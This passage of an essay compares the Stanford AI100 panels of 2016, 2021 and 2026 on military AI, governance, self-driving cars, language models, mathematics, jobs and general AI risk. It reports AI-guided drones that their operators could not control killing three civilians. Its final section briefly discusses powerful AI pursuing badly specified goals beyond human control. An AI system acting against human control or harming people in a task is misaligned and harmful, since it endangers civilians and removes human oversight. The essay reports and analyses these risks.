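By 2026 these subjects had become prominent in the study. Smith lists among the 2026 panel's main findings that military AI has gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts". "Hypothetical" is too weak a word for the older defensive systems that the 2021 panel had described, but the change since then is large. Steckler (2026) wrote in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones were reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East.

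On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. AI guided the drones, and their operators could not control them. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) wrote that developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, some of which were near a gas station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett called the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, and argued that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime even though the civilians were not the target. Drones like these have now been deployed, so the argument against regulating weapons that nobody has deployed no longer applies to them.

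General-purpose AI is also used in military planning. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. Because the same model can help with office work and with a war, a regulator who looks only at the product will miss a great deal, while regulating only its use means examining what the armed forces do with it. The 2016 panel identified the same problem with software components, on a much smaller scale.

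The 2026 panel found AI governance fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security, with little international consensus on its direction. It also found frontier development concentrated among a few American and Chinese actors. The Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) attributed gaps in the governance of military AI partly to the lack of a single authoritative body. Some applications fall under several frameworks and others under none. The 2021 panel's hope that coordination would reduce rivalry looks optimistic given these findings.

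Domestic AI law has grown unevenly since 2021. The European Union turned its proposals into the AI Act, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded that US federal policy shifted toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. California's law on frontier AI, whose main provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and incident reports, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. Less than three weeks before those provisions took effect, the president issued an order seeking to curb the states' power to make such rules.

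## How mature each panel thought the field was

Littman's 2021 panel wanted more oversight partly because it thought AI was now being used outside the laboratory. The panel concluded that the field's successes had led to an "inflection point", which made it urgent to think seriously about the downsides of using AI so widely. Stanford HAI used a similar phrase, "a critical turning point", when it announced the report. Much of the report's evidence comes from everyday uses of AI, such as dictating to a phone, choosing what to buy or watch, and improving the background on a conference call.

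This argument for urgency depends more on how many people use AI, and for what, than on how capable it is. A biased hiring tool that is harmless in a laboratory can do harm once a company uses it, even if it becomes no more capable. The panel could therefore worry about AI even though it found the technology unimpressive on several points.

AI also moved into daily life unevenly. Speech and image software had become commonplace, and AI for reading medical images had gone from academic research to commercial products, but most types of robot were still "lab-bound". The panel thought applications tended to stall because nobody had collected suitable data or worked out how to fit the software into a workplace, and seldom because of the algorithms.

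### Self-driving cars

Stone's 2016 panel expected autonomous transportation to become commonplace soon. It wrote of a sudden transition and repeated a prediction that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020. The panel reasoned from perception software, which could already recognize and track objects about as well as people could, and expected better planning to follow. It also thought these cars would strongly influence public opinion of AI, because they would be most people's first experience of an AI system with a physical body.

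The 2021 annotators called the 2020 date overly optimistic. In its answer on the most important advances, the 2021 panel wrote that the hopes for rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize". The panel thought the reasons might be complicated, but it stressed that the need for exceptional safety in a complex physical environment had made the problem harder and more expensive than people had anticipated.

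Driverless cars were running in a few places by then, including Phoenix, Arizona, where the weather and roads are unusually easy, and an area outside Beijing where remote drivers could take over through a fast mobile connection. Driver assistance turned out to be much easier than driverless operation and had spread widely, with cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic and systems that keep it in its lane. The panel even counted an "accident-avoiding car" among the old challenges that researchers had fully or significantly solved.

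Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had served on the 2016 panel, gave a more cautious forecast than the one in its report. He predicted that driverless taxi services would reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities no earlier than 2028. By 2025 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was carrying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. The 2016 panel's forecast for 2020 was clearly wrong, but its broader expectation that self-driving cars would be part of city life by 2030 has held up better.

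### Language models and the limits of scale

Stone's panel gave language much less attention than cars. It wrote that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks to find patterns in data, was making inroads into language, audio and speech. Five years later, Littman's panel described "a major leap" in language.

The big advance came from models that learn by predicting missing words. Given the words "I really enjoyed reading your", a model learns that "book" is more likely to come next than "bicycle". The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label examples by hand, and developers can train on enormous quantities of writing. A new kind of neural network, the transformer, made this work much better by giving more weight to the relevant words in a passage, even when they are far apart.

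AI100's 2021 panel was impressed by language models but saw clear limits. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could write news stories, poems and computer code that often passed for human work. They outscored people on large quizzes, partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the tests, but still did much worse than people on questions that come up naturally. They made mistakes in long passages and could produce racist or sexist statements. The panel concluded that they had no deep understanding of what they processed, and that part of the art of using them was "finding scenarios where their incomplete mastery still provides value".

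The panel also cited evidence that larger models would perform better. In that research, performance appeared to follow a power law, meaning that the error falls by roughly the same percentage each time developers multiply the data or the model size by a given factor. Improvement then continues for as long as someone can pay for more scaling. But the panel doubted that scaling would be enough, and thought that a robust ability to apply learning to new tasks would probably require combining statistical methods with logic.

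Standing question 12 was about the choice between general methods that learn from data and specialized methods that experts design for each problem. The panel wrote that general methods had won in the 2010s but were running into limits on computing power, data and sustainability. It also described them as brittle and lacking a grasp of meaning. "The recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end", it wrote. It expected researchers to need hand-coded methods as well as faster processors and more data.

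According to Smith, the 2026 panel found that scaling, which means building systems with more and more computing power and data, drove the main advances in generative AI over the previous five years. Deep learning therefore became more dominant in the period when the 2021 panel thought it might fade.

The 2021 panel identified real limits on data and computing. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 2026 panel's view that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. Wooldridge's 2026 panel thinks further progress will come from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer before they answer. Longer reasoning is still a general method, quite different from the hand-coded components the 2021 panel had in mind. The 2021 warning came just before five years of rapid progress, so the new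 one may not mean that a slowdown is coming.

### Mathematics and scientific discovery

In its answer on grand challenges, AI100's 2021 panel revisited a list that the AI pioneer Raj Reddy had presented in 1988. The panel counted a champion chess machine and a translating telephone as solved, and mathematical discovery as unsolved. Computers could check proofs, and some could prove theorems by brute force. But they could not yet come up with an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way that people could understand.

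The panel also described a more precise target. An AI system would have to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, within the time allowed to human contestants. It would also have to write its solutions in a form a computer program could check in ten minutes.

Google's Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-medal score in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. It wrote its solutions in ordinary language, so it didn't meet the exact terms of the challenge, but the difference soon mattered little. The 2026 panel listed mathematics, software development and the creative industries among the fields that AI was already transforming, though people had believed them beyond its reach. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November 2026.

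Littman's panel was right that mathematical discovery was an open challenge in 2021, and it set no date for a solution. Its definition also covered both posing a conjecture and proving it, and the Riemann proof bears only on the second, because Bernhard Riemann posed the conjecture in 1859. Still, the panel's answer gave readers no reason to expect such a result within five years.

The panel was more hopeful about science in general. It praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It also described a 2016 proposal by panel member Hiroaki Kitano for an "AI Scientist" that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. The system would choose its own research goals, design experiments and explain why its findings mattered. Smith reports that the 2026 panel took the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry as recognition that AI is transforming science.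 Those prizes went to people, including two of AlphaFold's developers, who shared half of the chemistry award, so they are stronger evidence that AI is a valuable scientific tool than that it can work as an independent scientist.

### Jobs and the economy

Stone's panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. It also expected AI to create new kinds of jobs, but warned that people would find it harder to imagine these than to name the jobs at risk. The 2021 annotators thought the earlier fears about employment had been premature.

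AI100's 2021 panel, in its answer on socioeconomic relationships, noted that people have long feared machines would take their jobs. The Roman emperor Vespasian rejected a labor-saving construction technology because it might reduce employment, and in the 1960s, arguably a golden age for American workers, experts warned that machines could devastate the job market. AI hadn't yet had a large effect on the overall economy, possibly because companies used it only in narrow areas. Most of the rise in inequality came before AI was widely used commercially. Globalization, the business cycle and the pandemic had all mattered far more than AI.

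The panel did not take this as proof that workers were safe. A company might use AI to shift income from its workers to its owners without producing any more. Inequality would then increase while productivity stayed flat, so productivity figures would not show AI's effects. The panel saw no evidence of this yet but thought it worth watching closely.

The 2026 panel found that investment in data centers and chips had surpassed earlier booms, according to Constantin, and that the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025. But the panel still could not see AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way".

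That conclusion is about the benefits of using AI, but the same panel found that investment in building it was already propping up parts of the US economy and raising fears of a financial bubble. In 2021, companies' limited use of AI could explain the missing gains. That explanation is much weaker now that AI has attracted so much money and so many users.

Another possible explanation is that AI can be useful to a great many people and still be a poor investment so far. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI by early 2026, up from $112 billion the year before. This is consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so much of their value reaches users without becoming revenue. AI companies' revenue was also rising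 at historically fast rates, but so was their spending on computing. These figures don't settle the 2021 panel's question about how companies will divide the gains between workers and owners.

### General AI and threats to humankind

The 2016 panel was firm about the dangers most familiar from films. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It explained that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. The word "imminent" makes this a fairly modest claim. But the panel also wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", which goes well beyond a judgment about the next 15 years.

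Littman's panel made no such claim about what was possible. In answering standing question 5, it distinguished narrow AI, which excels at specific tasks, from general AI, which would have the flexibility of human intelligence. All the best applications of the day were narrow. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, could only play Go. Later versions needed far less human guidance, but each trained player could still play only the game it was trained on.

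AI100's 2021 panel saw progress on three abilities that a more general system would need: learning without human labels, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and applying knowledge from one task to another. It singled out transformers as promising because developers could use them on text, images and protein structures, then adapt them to a new task with little extra training. Transformers are the basis of the language models that became popular soon afterwards.

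The 2021 panel was less successful in judging how far they would go. It thought AI was still very far from human abilities in common sense, which includes understanding cause and effect and seeing analogies. It suggested that AI might never acquire common sense, or general intelligence, without a closer connection to the physical world. Constantin reports that by 2026 Wooldridge was saying powerful general-purpose tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". These tools count against the panel's doubts even if they don't match every human ability, because they do a wide range of intellectual work after learning mostly from recorded data.

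The 2021 panel described building machines that cooperate with people and make decisions that fit "fluid and complex human values and preferences" as perhaps the most inspiring challenge of all. Its discussion of how to align AI with human values was mainly about society. The panel considered it naive to look for one universal set of values to build into a machine, because values differ between cultures and change over time. Even a rule against killing has exceptions that societies disagree about, and highway designers accept some deaths in exchange for faster traffic.

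The panel also warned against judging AI by narrow tests. It cited a finding from economics that when only some parts of success are easy to measure, rewarding those parts can make the overall outcome worse. The panel used this to explain biased software, whose developers had pursued accuracy on existing data and neglected the harm that different errors do to people. The same reasoning underlies a more drastic worry, that a powerful AI system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways people can't stop.

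That worry became better known between the two reports. In 2019 Stuart Russell, who had questioned the 2016 panel's optimism, published *Human Compatible*, a book about giving AI the right objectives. The 2021 annotators had this book in mind when they clarified the phrase "compatible with human cognition", which had needed no explanation in 2016.

The 2021 panel mentioned loss of control in its answer on AI's most pressing dangers, and it noted new research on making systems less dependent on explicit objectives. It spent the rest of the answer on "subtler dangers at present". The panel was more concerned about the harm AI was already doing to people than about future systems escaping control. Elsewhere it wrote approvingly that the public was starting to move beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears".

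Smith reports that the 2026 panel found that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were emerging. It named cybersecurity as a major area for the abuse of AI, and one where powerful systems might themselves cause real-world harm. This makes the 2021 panel's brief treatment of control look like a misjudgment, and the 2016 panel's reassurance look much too broad. The 2026 panel also wrote that existing ethical concerns needed ever more attention.

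The 2026 panel also compared developments since 2021 with the 2021 panel's assessments. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, sat on both panels. The 2026 panel concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026. It expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the current pace continues.
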